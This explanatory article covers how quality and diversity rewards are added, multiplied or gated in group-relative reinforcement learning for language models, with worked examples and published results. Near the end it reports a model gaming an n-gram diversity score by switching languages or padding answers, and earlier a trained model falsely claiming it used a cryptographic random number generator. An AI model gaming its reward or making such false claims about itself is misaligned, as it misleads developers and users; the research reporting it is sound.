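# Combining quality and diversity rewards in language-model training: adding, multiplying and gating

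## What are the two rewards, and how does group-relative training use them?

In reinforcement learning, one of the last stages of training a language model, the model writes answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. If the score measures only quality, the model tends to give much the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, which researchers call mode collapse. A common remedy is a second score that measures how much an answer differs from the model's other answers to the same prompt. Training needs one number per answer, so the designer has to combine the two scores. The main options are to add them, multiply them, or count the diversity score only for answers that are good enough.

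### Why quality alone narrows the answers

If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's expected score is its chance of being right. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that this score does not depend on which right answers the model gives. A model that always solves a problem by one method scores the same as one that solves it by five methods equally often.

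Collapse therefore comes from sampling rather than from the objective. In each round the algorithm draws a few answers, and the more common method turns up more often among them. Each appearance raises its probability, so it turns up even more often in the next round. Lochab and colleagues prove that the lead of one correct answer over another (measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) grows in expectation by an amount proportional to the gap between the two probabilities. The rarer answer eventually drops out, because with K samples per prompt, an answer whose probability is far below 1/K is rarely drawn and so rarely reinforced. They also checked this mechanism in a toy setting with three correct outputs, where they could read off the whole distribution at every step. Even when all the outputs started equally likely, chance put one correct output slightly ahead, and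 training amplified its lead until it took over.

The loss of diversity has a simpler cause when answers differ in their expected score. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a question with a true split of 70% yes and 30% no. A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce that split, while a model trained on the score learns to say yes every time, because yes is more likely to be correct on any single guess.

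Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour, called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning to hold it off. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect of a weak penalty in very small models that choose each token based only on the previous one. After training from eight random starting points, 99.6% of outputs were valid on average, but entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are, had fallen to 0.23, close to its minimum of zero.

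Reinforcement learning causes only part of the loss of diversity, and in some models only a small part. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of their training. In the line that writes out long reasoning, the earlier stage of imitating example answers removed 62% of the original diversity, averaged over 15 tasks, and the reinforcement stage restored 4%. A version that went straight from the raw model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Losses on individual tasks could be larger, and on grade-school maths the reinforcement stage of another line alone removed 37% of the original diversity. Some of the loss is also welcome, because varied mistakes disappear as a model learns to answer correctly. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the drop on one coding benchmark,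 but 83% on a test of following instructions. A diversity reward in the last stage can therefore address only part of the problem, and it should not be used to try to restore all the lost variety.

### Where the narrowing matters

Diversity hardly matters for a factual question with one answer, but it matters in brainstorming, where the value lies in the whole set of ideas. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes an experiment in which people invented toys from a brick and a fan. ChatGPT could improve individual ideas, but 94% of the ideas from its users shared overlapping concepts. Axios' *Study* (2025) reported that nine participants independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the percentage is weak evidence about current systems.

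Newer models still often repeat the same ideas in creative writing. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. But they are sceptical of the wider alarm about sameness. Time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried, and the remaining responses included many less common comparisons. They also note that the best-known study of sameness across models collected no human answers for comparison, and that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity. If prompting is enough, retraining is unnecessary. This objection is strongest for open-ended writing, where a user can simply ask for something unusual.

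Repeated attempts at a hard problem make the strongest case for training, I would say, if only because the benefit is easy to measure.

In a search for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, only one of many attempts has to succeed. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) says that a narrow range of outputs does the most harm in Lean proofs and very difficult maths problems.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model solves half the problems in a test every time and the other half never, while a second model solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts the consistent model is still at 50%, and the varied one reaches about 94%. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of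 k would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the result is averaged over the problems. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents the DARLING method, estimates pass@k up to k = 128 from 256 responses per problem.

Sampling a model many times can reveal correct solutions that a single attempt misses. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The untrained model's pass@1 on these problems was 0.235, but its pass@64 was 1.00, so it could already solve every one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that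 trained models no longer reach correct solutions to some problems that their base models could solve. It is unsettled whether reinforcement learning can also add new abilities, though the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that it may do so near the limit of what the base model can do.

### The quality reward and the diversity score

For maths and code, a checker compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests, and the quality reward, r, is 1 or 0. No such checker exists for a story or a piece of advice, so developers use a reward model, a separate model that learns from comparisons between responses and outputs a real number. Li and colleagues used a checker for competition maths and a reward model for general instructions. A reward model's outputs have no natural zero and no fixed range, which matters when developers combine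 them with another score. Some hand-built scores fall between these two kinds. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) averages three subscores for things such as completeness and adherence to the prompt, which gives one of five values from −1 to 1.

The diversity score, D, needs a distance between two responses. Write d(i, j) for the distance between response i and response j, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a group of n responses to the same prompt, the diversity score of response i is its average distance from the other members:

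Dᵢ = (sum of d(i, j) over all j other than i) / (n − 1)

Li and colleagues get their distances from an equivalence judge, a classifier that labels two responses as the same or different in meaning. The distance is then 0 or 1, and D is the share of the other responses that the judge labels as different. In their example of four programming jokes, two play on the double meaning of "bug" and the other two each differ from every other joke. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so it has a D of 2/3. The other two jokes each have a D of 1.

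Researchers choose what counts as a distinct answer. In maths, all correct responses share the same final result, so the judge has to compare methods. The short-story paper compares genre, style, tone and named entities. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) replaces the average distance with the distance to the nearest other response, so two near-copies score low even if the rest of the group is far away.

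Whichever distance is used, a response's D depends on the other responses in its group. The same joke can score 1 in one group and 1/3 in the next. With an equivalence judge and independent samples, the expected D of an answer is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer, so rarer answers score higher on average.

### One update of GRPO

Most of the work on combined rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second large network to predict how well the model would do on a prompt, then compared each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO instead compares it with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, which saves the memory the second network would need.

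1. The model writes a group of n responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; many later experiments use six or eight.
2. A checker or reward model gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. This is mean-centring. Responses above the average now have a positive number and those below it a negative one.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. This is spread division.
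5. It raises the probability of every token in the responses with positive numbers and lowers the probability of every token in those with negative numbers, in proportion to the size of the number.

The number that comes out of step 4 is the advantage, A. For response i in a group with rewards r₁ to rₙ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

A course by Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, works through a group of eight responses with four correct. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.53, which makes the advantage about +0.94 for each correct response and −0.94 for each wrong one. (The figure of 0.53 comes from dividing by n − 1 inside the standard deviation. Dividing by n gives 0.5, and advantages of exactly +1 and −1.)

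Clipping and a KL penalty limit the update in step 5. Clipping stops a response from adding to the update once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the rewarded direction. The KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference version. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantages to zero in this case, so the model learns nothing from that group's rewards.

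Some methods skip step 4, the division by the spread. The variant Dr. GRPO does, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains, and so does DARLING. The division also changes how much a diversity score counts, so the examples below stop at step 3 unless otherwise noted.

### Three ways to merge the scores

A combined reward changes only step 2. The total takes the place of r, and the rest of the update runs as before.

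| Scheme | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Additive | r + λD for every response |
| Multiplicative | r × D for every response |
| Gated | r + λD for a response that passes a quality test, r alone otherwise |

The weight λ sets how much diversity counts relative to quality, and λ = 0 reduces to training on quality alone. The multiplicative scheme has no such weight. DARLING multiplies the two rewards, and Li and colleagues also tested an additive version. ExTra uses gating, so a response earns its novelty bonus only if it is correct. Hu and colleagues add this bonus after normalising the quality reward rather than before. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses a reward model instead of a checker, so its gate needs a threshold, which it derives for each prompt from the frozen starting model's scores.

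### The six-response group

We can compare the schemes using an example in which a model writes six responses to a maths problem. Three are correct and use method A, one is correct and uses method B, and two are wrong in different ways. An equivalence judge assigns a distance of 0 to any two responses that both use method A, and 1 to every other pair.

Each method-A response differs from three of the other five responses, so its diversity score is 3/5, or 0.6. The method-B response and each wrong response differ from all five others, so they score 1. The average quality reward is 4/6, or 0.667, and subtracting it from each response's quality reward gives the last column of the table.

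| Responses | Number | Quality r | Diversity D | Advantage from quality alone, before spread division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method A | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.333 |
| Correct, method B | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.333 |
| Wrong, all different | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.667 |

The quality reward alone gives each of the four correct responses the same +0.333. Three of them use method A, so method A receives +1.0 in total, while method B receives +0.333. A single update therefore reinforces the method that was already more common three times as strongly, which is the imbalance that Lochab and colleagues describe.

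## When does an added diversity bonus pay for wrong answers?

The additive scheme gives every response a bonus of λD, so a wrong answer is rewarded just for being unusual. In the six-response group, each method-A response gets 1 + 0.6λ, the method-B response gets 1 + λ, and each wrong response gets λ. The table gives the results for two values of λ, with advantages shown before dividing by the spread.

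| Responses | Reward at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 3 | Advantage at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method A (three) | 1.6 | +0.133 | 2.8 | −0.267 |
| Correct, method B (one) | 2 | +0.533 | 4 | +0.933 |
| Wrong, all different (two) | 1 | −0.467 | 3 | −0.067 |

At λ = 1 the bonus works roughly as intended. All four correct responses gain and both wrong ones lose. Method B receives +0.533 and the three method-A responses receive +0.4 in total, so the update no longer favours the method that was already common. At λ = 3 a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct method-A answer, and the update pushes each method-A response down four times as hard as each wrong one.

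The bonus changes a response's advantage by λ times the difference between its D and the group's average D of 0.8. A method-A response has an advantage of 0.333 − 0.2λ, and a wrong response has −0.667 + 0.2λ. When λ exceeds 1.67, training makes method-A responses less likely even though they are correct. Above 2.5, a wrong response has a higher advantage than a method-A response. Above 3.33, wrong responses have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely. Dividing by the group's spread doesn't change these thresholds, because it divides all six advantages by the same positive number.

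Smaller weights still reduce the penalty for wrong answers. At λ = 1, it falls by 30%, from 0.667 to 0.467. In this group, λ = 0.83 removes the bias towards the common method by giving the two correct methods equal total pushes, but it also reduces the penalty by a quarter, to 0.5.

### The number of right answers sets the limit

The limit of 2.5 applies only to this group. In general, a wrong answer outranks a right one when its extra diversity is worth more than the one point for correctness:

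λ × (D of the wrong answer − D of the right answer) > 1

The diversity score D lies between 0 and 1. If the checker gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, adding D with a weight of 1 or less cannot give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a right one.

For larger weights, the outcome depends on how many right answers the model gives. Suppose it spreads its responses evenly over m distinct correct answers. Each then has an expected D of 1 − 1/m and earns 1 + λ(1 − 1/m) on average. A new wrong answer matches almost nothing, so its D is close to 1 and it earns about λ. The wrong answer earns more when

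λ > 1 + λ − λ/m, which simplifies to λ > m.

With λ = 3 and a single right answer, a right response earns 1 and a new wrong one earns about 3. With three right answers, both earn about 3, and with ten, the right response earns 3.7 and the wrong one 3. The diversity weight λ therefore has to be lowest for prompts with one right answer. Since a training set usually mixes prompts with different numbers of right answers, a designer who wants a single λ has to choose it for the prompts with the fewest.

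The number of distinct right answers, m, depends on the diversity measure. For a maths problem, m is 1 if the judge compares final results and can be higher if it compares methods. Extra methods raise the limit on λ only if the model actually uses them. If the model gives one correct answer with probability p, a rare wrong answer outranks that answer when λ exceeds 1/p. Models that have collapsed onto one method most need a diversity bonus, but their p is close to 1, so the limit on λ is also close to 1, however many methods a textbook would list.

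A wrong answer can also gain probability without outscoring any correct one. Its advantage is positive when λ times the gap between its D and the group's average D exceeds the share of correct responses, which is small on hard prompts. Suppose a group of six has one correct response, four copies of the same mistake and one different mistake. The correct response and the unusual mistake each have a D of 1, the four copies each have 0.4, and the average is 0.6. The unusual mistake has a positive advantage once λ exceeds 0.42, although the correct response's reward is still one point higher. If all six are wrong, any positive λ reinforces the more unusual mistakes.

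### Quality scores without a fixed scale

All these limits assume that a right answer scores exactly one point more than a wrong one. A reward model's scores have no such fixed unit, so the effect of the bonus depends on how widely they spread. Suppose the scores for one prompt run from 2.1 to 2.4 and those for another from −6 to 8. With λ = 1, the bonus can overturn every quality judgement on the first prompt but hardly changes the order on the second. The scores also lack a natural zero, but this does no harm here because mean-centring removes any constant that the model adds to all of them.

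Standardising quality and diversity before adding them, by subtracting each term's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes λ comparable across prompts. λ is then the number of standard deviations of quality that one standard deviation of diversity is worth. The bonus can still reward wrong answers. In the six-response group, a wrong answer now outscores a method-A answer once λ exceeds 1.06, instead of 2.5, because D varied less than r and was therefore scaled up more.

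ExTra standardises only the quality reward. Its bonus coefficient is the extra normalised advantage that a maximally novel correct response gets over a minimally novel one. *CDE* (2025) gives a larger curiosity bonus to responses with high perplexity, meaning those to which the model assigned low probability. Adding this bonus directly can make training unstable, so the method rescales it and caps it at a fixed fraction of the absolute value of the original reward. If a wrong answer scores exactly 0, the cap is also 0, so the rule acts as a gate and the answer gets no bonus.

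Rescaling does not determine which differences deserve a bonus. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that diversity bonuses need careful tuning and make the trained model highly sensitive to the choice of diversity measure. Multiplying the quality and diversity scores, as Li and colleagues do in DARLING, removes the bonus weight λ but still requires choosing a diversity measure.

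### DIVER's test of who should get the bonus

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests what happens when wrong answers earn a diversity bonus. Its method, DIVER, uses GRPO with eight responses per maths problem. One diversity measure is how few word sequences a response shares with the others, and the second is the share of its formulas that appear in no other response. By default, λ starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training, and the diversity score is capped at 0.65. Most of the experiments start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for maths.

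DIVER compares four rules, which give the bonus to correct responses only, to all responses, to wrong responses only, or to all responses with a penalty for length. Rewarding diversity in all responses or only in wrong ones severely lowered test accuracy. It also made responses much longer, because the model could raise its diversity score by writing more. The length penalty limited this growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct responses avoided both problems. DIVER's final version does this, so it belongs with the gated schemes even though its basic formula is additive. The paper reports this comparison as training curves without a table of final scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

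The failure is surprising at such a small weight, because at λ = 0.1 a wrong answer can never outrank a right one. In a group of eight with at least one correct response, a wrong answer cannot reach a positive advantage, because the share of correct responses is at least 0.125 and the bonus adds at most 0.1. If the comparison used the standard weight, the damage must have built up in other ways. The effect of slightly weaker penalties may have accumulated over hundreds of updates, or groups with no correct response may have done most of the harm, because their rewards differed only in diversity. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tend to think the danger lies in hard problems, where diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness. The poor accuracy under the length penalty suggests that long responses were not the whole problem.

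Their comparison of finished models also counts against rewarding variety for its own sake. A version of GRPO with looser clipping produced the most varied text, with a diversity score of 0.805 against DIVER's 0.702, but its pass@8 was lower, at 57.4% against 60.8%. Two other methods had both less variety and lower pass@8 than DIVER, so more variety did not always go with a lower pass@8. A diversity score that includes wrong responses is therefore a poor indicator of how many problems a model can solve.

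Hu, Zhang and colleagues also state a theorem that adding their diversity bonus never changes which behaviour is optimal, for any λ. This seems to make any gate unnecessary. They define the bonus token by token, as the change in the diversity of the text so far, which is a form of potential-based reward shaping. When the algorithm sums these changes over a response, the intermediate scores cancel and leave the diversity score of the finished text, apart from a discount factor.

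A simple case contradicts this claim. Suppose a prompt has one right answer, diversity is scored by an equivalence judge, and λ = 2. A model that always gives the right answer gets a reward of 1 per response, with no diversity bonus because its responses all match. A model that scatters its responses over many wrong answers gets almost 2. The classical guarantee for this kind of shaping requires the potential to end at the same value for every finished response, but here it ends at the response's own diversity score. The theorem therefore doesn't justify rewarding wrong answers for diversity, and DIVER's own experiment is a good reason to avoid it.

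### Entropy bonuses on tasks with few or many solutions

An entropy bonus is a close relative of the additive scheme. It rewards a response for being improbable under the model, without comparing it with the rest of the group, and it makes no distinction between right and wrong. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, write the reward as

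r − γ log π(y)

where π(y) is the starting model's probability of response y and γ is the weight. Unlike D, this bonus has no ceiling. A wrong answer outranks a right one when γ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities exceeds 1. With γ = 0.1, the wrong answer has to be about 22,000 times rarer. That sounds safe, but if two responses have 300 tokens each and one is 10% less likely at every token, their probabilities already differ by a factor of many billions. No positive weight rules out the problem entirely.

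Gai and colleagues tested the idea on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. An entropy bonus did better than plain GRPO on Countdown but worse on MATH500. An entropy penalty, which favours probable responses, had the opposite effects.

They suspected that the number of valid solutions explained the difference, so they extended the comparison to four tasks. Countdown-3 uses only the problems with three numbers. In Knights and Knaves, the model must work out from a set of statements who tells the truth and who lies.

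| Task | Average number of solutions | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8, GRPO with entropy bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | 47.1% | 38.1% | −9.0 |
| Maths | 3.7 | 78.6% | 72.6% | −6.0 |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | 97.7% | 98.7% | +1.0 |
| Countdown | 15.7 | 73.4% | 76.8% | +3.4 |

The order fits the hypothesis perfectly, but there are only four tasks, and they differ in other ways. Training on Knights and Knaves used a larger model than training on Countdown, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and ran for 100 steps instead of 320. On Countdown-3, plain GRPO already reached 97.7%, so the bonus had little room to help.

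Gai and colleagues obtained the solution counts by asking GPT-5 how many different approaches each of 200 problems per task allows. A Knights and Knaves puzzle normally has one valid assignment of roles, so the average of 1.5 must partly reflect different ways of reasoning. The counts correspond to m only if the diversity measure also compares approaches.

Their explanation is that the bonus increases diversity but loses some correctness, which is worthwhile only where many solutions exist. The limit λ > m suggests that the loss of correctness also depends on the number of solutions. When there are few right answers, each is common and earns a small bonus, so the same weight favours mistakes relatively more. Both accounts predict that the bonus goes from harmful to helpful as the number of solutions grows, and the four results don't show which account is right. Under either one, a weight's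 success on Countdown is no evidence that the same weight is safe on maths problems.

### Opposite rules for right and wrong responses

The remedy that Gai and colleagues propose is to reverse the bonus for wrong responses. Their method, DS-GRPO, first computes the ordinary advantage A and then adjusts it:

- For a correct response, the new advantage is A − γₚ log π(y), so rarer correct responses gain more.
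- For a wrong response, the new advantage is A + γₙ log π(y), so rarer wrong responses lose more.

Here π is the model that produced the samples. On Countdown, the two weights were 0.03 and 0.01, and DS-GRPO raised pass@k by about four points at every k tested. Across several models and five maths benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7.

An ablation tested the two halves of the rule separately. Changing the advantage only for correct responses helped mainly at large k, as one would expect from more varied solutions. Changing it only for wrong responses helped at every k. The full method beat both. This suggests that a designer loses nothing by not rewarding unusual mistakes, and may even gain by discouraging them.

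In a separate comparison with the untrained model, DS-GRPO and GRPO had nearly the same pass@k between k = 16 and k = 128, with GRPO up to half a point ahead. DS-GRPO was clearly ahead at the smallest and largest k. With a single attempt, it improved on the untrained model by 12.7 points, and GRPO by 9.5. With 8,192 attempts, DS-GRPO was 1.6 points better than the untrained model, while GRPO was 3.8 points worse.

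Gai and colleagues also prove a result about a simpler version that adjusts the reward only for correct responses. If training may move the model only a limited distance from its starting point, then for any entropy bonus within that limit, some correct-only bonus does at least as well on correctness without reducing diversity among the correct answers. The proof gives both models the same spread over correct answers. The ordinary entropy bonus also flattens the distribution over wrong answers, which uses some of the permitted movement without any benefit. The paper's printed inequality for diversity points the wrong way, since smaller values mean more diversity under its definition, but this doesn't affect the result because the two spreads are equal. The result assumes that training has access to the correct reward for every possible response, which no real training run has.

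*CDE* contains the best argument for applying the bonus to wrong answers. Because its bonus is smaller for likely responses, a confident wrong answer ends up with a larger penalty than a hesitant one. This seems sensible, since confident mistakes most need correcting, but DS-GRPO does the reverse. The disagreement is about where probability goes when training takes it away from a common mistake. Gai and colleagues note that ordinary training already reduces common mistakes the most, which spreads the remaining probability of error over many rarer ones. A bonus for rare mistakes adds to this spreading, and the model can replace one confident error with a wide range of unlikely ones.

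### Is a small weight good enough?

Adding a diversity bonus takes one line of code and needs no quality threshold, which is hard to set when quality comes from a reward model because no score clearly separates good from bad. A wrong answer may also contain a promising idea, and on a prompt where the model keeps making the same mistake, almost any change could help it find the right approach. With a checker, a wrong answer never ranks above a right one if the bonus's weight, λ, is below 1. A developer could reasonably conclude that a small, well-tuned λ is harmless.

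Some results support this. The entropy bonus helped on Countdown, where valid equations are plentiful. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), which studies whether training on puzzles carries over to maths, compared a plain entropy bonus with a novelty bonus for correct responses only in small pilots. The plain bonus matched the novelty bonus but was less stable. Variants that put entropy into the advantage fell below the baseline. The pilots were only used to choose a method for the larger runs, so they are weak evidence for either side.

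The evidence from maths is much less favourable. Gai and colleagues tried four weights for the entropy bonus, from 0.005 to 0.05, and reported the one with the best pass@64. Even that weight did worse on MATH500 than no bonus. DIVER's weight of 0.1 is well inside the range that is safe according to the arithmetic, but giving the bonus to wrong responses still ruined accuracy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that performance barely changed across a range of weights, with only a slight drop at the larger ones. But they tested DIVER itself, which gives the bonus only to correct responses, so their result doesn't show which weights the plain additive scheme can tolerate.

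A very small weight may also do little good. In the six-response group, quality alone reinforces method A three times as strongly as method B. At λ = 0.1 the penalty for mistakes has barely changed, but the ratio is still 2.7, so the bonus has hardly corrected the imbalance it was meant to fix.

Plain adding is hard to justify for maths and code, because the checker has already labelled every response as right or wrong, so withholding the bonus from wrong ones needs no extra labelling. It is easier to justify for tasks with many valid answers, provided that the developer tunes λ on that task. It is also easier to justify for open-ended writing, where the main argument against a gate is that its threshold is hard to choose.

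## When does multiplying the two rewards help, and what new faults does it bring?

Multiplying the scores removes the reward for unusual mistakes. If a checker scores a wrong answer 0, the answer's total reward r × D is also 0, however unusual it is. A correct answer earns its diversity score. In the six-response group, each method-A response earns 0.6, the method-B response earns 1, and each wrong response earns 0.

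The additive scheme at λ = 1 gives each of these responses a reward exactly 1 higher than the multiplicative scheme does. Mean-centring removes that constant, so the two schemes produce identical advantages here. Both weaken the penalty for a mistake from 0.667 to 0.467. In GRPO, a wrong answer's penalty is the gap between its reward and the group's average, and multiplying by D lowers that average.

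The two schemes agree because both wrong answers are unique. For a correct response, r + D is 1 more than r × D. For a wrong response, the difference is D, which equals 1 only if the response matches nothing else in the group. The schemes differ in the earlier group, which has one correct response, four copies of the same mistake and one different mistake.

| Responses | Diversity D | Advantage, adding at λ = 1 | Advantage, multiplying |
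|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (one) | 1 | +1.233 | +0.833 |
| Common mistake (four) | 0.4 | −0.367 | −0.167 |
| Unusual mistake (one) | 1 | +0.233 | −0.167 |

Adding the two rewards makes the unusual mistake more likely, while multiplying them discourages all five mistakes equally. If all six responses are wrong, every product is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, while adding would reinforce the rarest mistake. Multiplying therefore helps most on hard prompts, where groups contain many mistakes, some of them repeated.

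### How DARLING works

DARLING is a full training method built on this product. For each prompt the model writes eight responses, and an equivalence judge sorts them into clusters with the same meaning. The method multiplies each response's D by its quality reward and then applies only mean-centring. (The printed definition sets the distance between two responses to 1 when the judge finds them equivalent. The worked example uses the reverse, which is clearly what Li and colleagues intend.)

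The experiment used two classifiers to judge whether responses differed. The one for general prompts was a small text classifier trained on 1,000 pairs of responses labelled by people. On 100 new pairs, it agreed with people 78% of the time, more often than GPT-4o or o1-mini did. There were no human labels for maths, so the second classifier was trained on labels from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which classed pairs of solutions by whether they used different strategies. This classifier was right on 89% of 200 new examples, measured against a language model's labels rather than people's. Llama's instructions also counted two solutions as different if they shared a general approach but diverged in a crucial step, so two solutions counted as distinct may use what a mathematician would call the same method.

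For instruction following, Li and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The quality reward came from the reward model Athene-RM-8B. The table shows the main results. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often GPT-4o preferred the model's response over a fixed competitor's, adjusted for length or style. EQ-Bench is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rating of the model's creative writing, and the last column is the number of distinct answers the model gives to the same prompt on NoveltyBench.

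| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, quality only | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

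Training the smaller model on quality alone removed more than half of its distinct answers. DARLING kept them and also scored higher on quality. Sampling more randomly from the quality-only model would not have achieved the same result, because DARLING stayed ahead on both quality and variety across a range of sampling temperatures (which control randomness).

The count of distinct answers somewhat overstates DARLING's diversity, because NoveltyBench's judge and DARLING's training judge were trained on the same human labels. DARLING was therefore trained to do well on a measure very close to the test. The quality scores don't have this problem, but they all come from language-model judges.

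Some of the published examples also show new faults. When asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without any explanation, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, but each time it added the explanation the user had asked it to leave out. When asked to pick a number, the original model always answered 53, while the DARLING-trained model answered 53, 73, 67 and 53. Three of those four responses included the claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a model that only writes text does not have. These examples compare DARLING only with the original model, so quality-only training might have produced the same faults.

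### Results in mathematics

In the maths experiments, a checker gave each answer a quality reward of 1 or 0, so the product was 0 for every wrong answer. Li and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, on 10,000 problems and tested them on four sets of competition questions. The table shows average results across the four sets.

| Model | Pass@1, quality only | Pass@1, DARLING | Pass@128, quality only | Pass@128, DARLING |
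|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 23.4% | 26.9% | 53.4% | 61.0% |
| 14B | 32.2% | 36.1% | 60.0% | 70.2% |

The paper's text gives the larger model's pass@1 gain as 1.9 points, but the average across its results on the four tests is 3.9 points. The pass@128 gains are 7.6 and 10.2 points.

DARLING's lead generally grows with the number of attempts. On the 2025 AIME, an American maths contest, the larger model scored almost the same with DARLING as with quality-only training at pass@1, and exactly the same at pass@8 (43.0%). With 128 attempts, it reached 71.3% with DARLING and 60.6% with quality-only training. On HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students and the hardest of the four tests, quality-only training left the smaller model's pass@128 at 26.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 27.1%, while DARLING raised it to 39.2%.

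Three of the four tests have only 30 problems each but make up three quarters of the average. A 10-point gain on one of them amounts to three problems. Still, pass@128 improved on all four tests for both models, so luck on a few problems is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Was it the multiplication that helped?

These experiments compare DARLING with training on quality alone, so they show that the whole method works but not that multiplying is better than adding. Li and colleagues tested that separately on the 8B Llama model. For the additive version, they standardised quality and diversity before summing them because the two have different scales.

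| Measure | Quality only | Standardised sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 48.74% | 53.17% | 55.15% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 57.01% | 60.82% | 65.34% |
| ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing | 61.1% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| ArenaHard 2.0, hard prompts | 33.9% | 32.7% | 31.1% |
| NoveltyBench, distinct answers | 2.08 | 5.23 | 5.49 |

Most of the improvement came from having a diversity reward at all. The standardised sum recovered nearly all the variety that quality-only training had lost, and it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points. Switching from the sum to the product added another 2.0 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gap between the sum and the product was 4.5 points before the length adjustment, which removed more than half of it. On ArenaHard, the differences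 between the two are well within the reported margins of error.

The product also used the raw quality score while the sum used a standardised one, so the two versions differ in more than the operation. Li and colleagues prefer multiplying mainly because it is simpler, with no weight to set and no scales to match. That is a reasonable practical argument, but the table doesn't support a stronger case for multiplying.

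More importantly, this comparison covered only tasks without a correctness checker. The main reason to multiply is that a checker's 0 cancels the diversity bonus for wrong answers, and a reward model doesn't give bad answers 0. The maths experiments did have a checker but included no additive version. The comparison therefore omits the setting where multiplying has its clearest advantage, and its near-tie is weak evidence about maths and code.

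### Correct answers that differ only on the surface

A correct response can still raise the product of its two rewards by being different in a useless way. Li and colleagues found this when they replaced the equivalence judge with a new diversity score, the share of a response's 4-grams (runs of four consecutive tokens) that appeared in no other response in the group.

On maths with the 4B model, this version had a pass@1 of 22.5%, against 23.4% for quality alone and 26.9% for DARLING. Its pass@128 was 54.5%, only one point above quality alone. The model had learned to raise its diversity score by switching to another language or writing about the problem's difficulty. In one example, it gave its final answer and then added sections on the tough parts, what it learned and similar problems.

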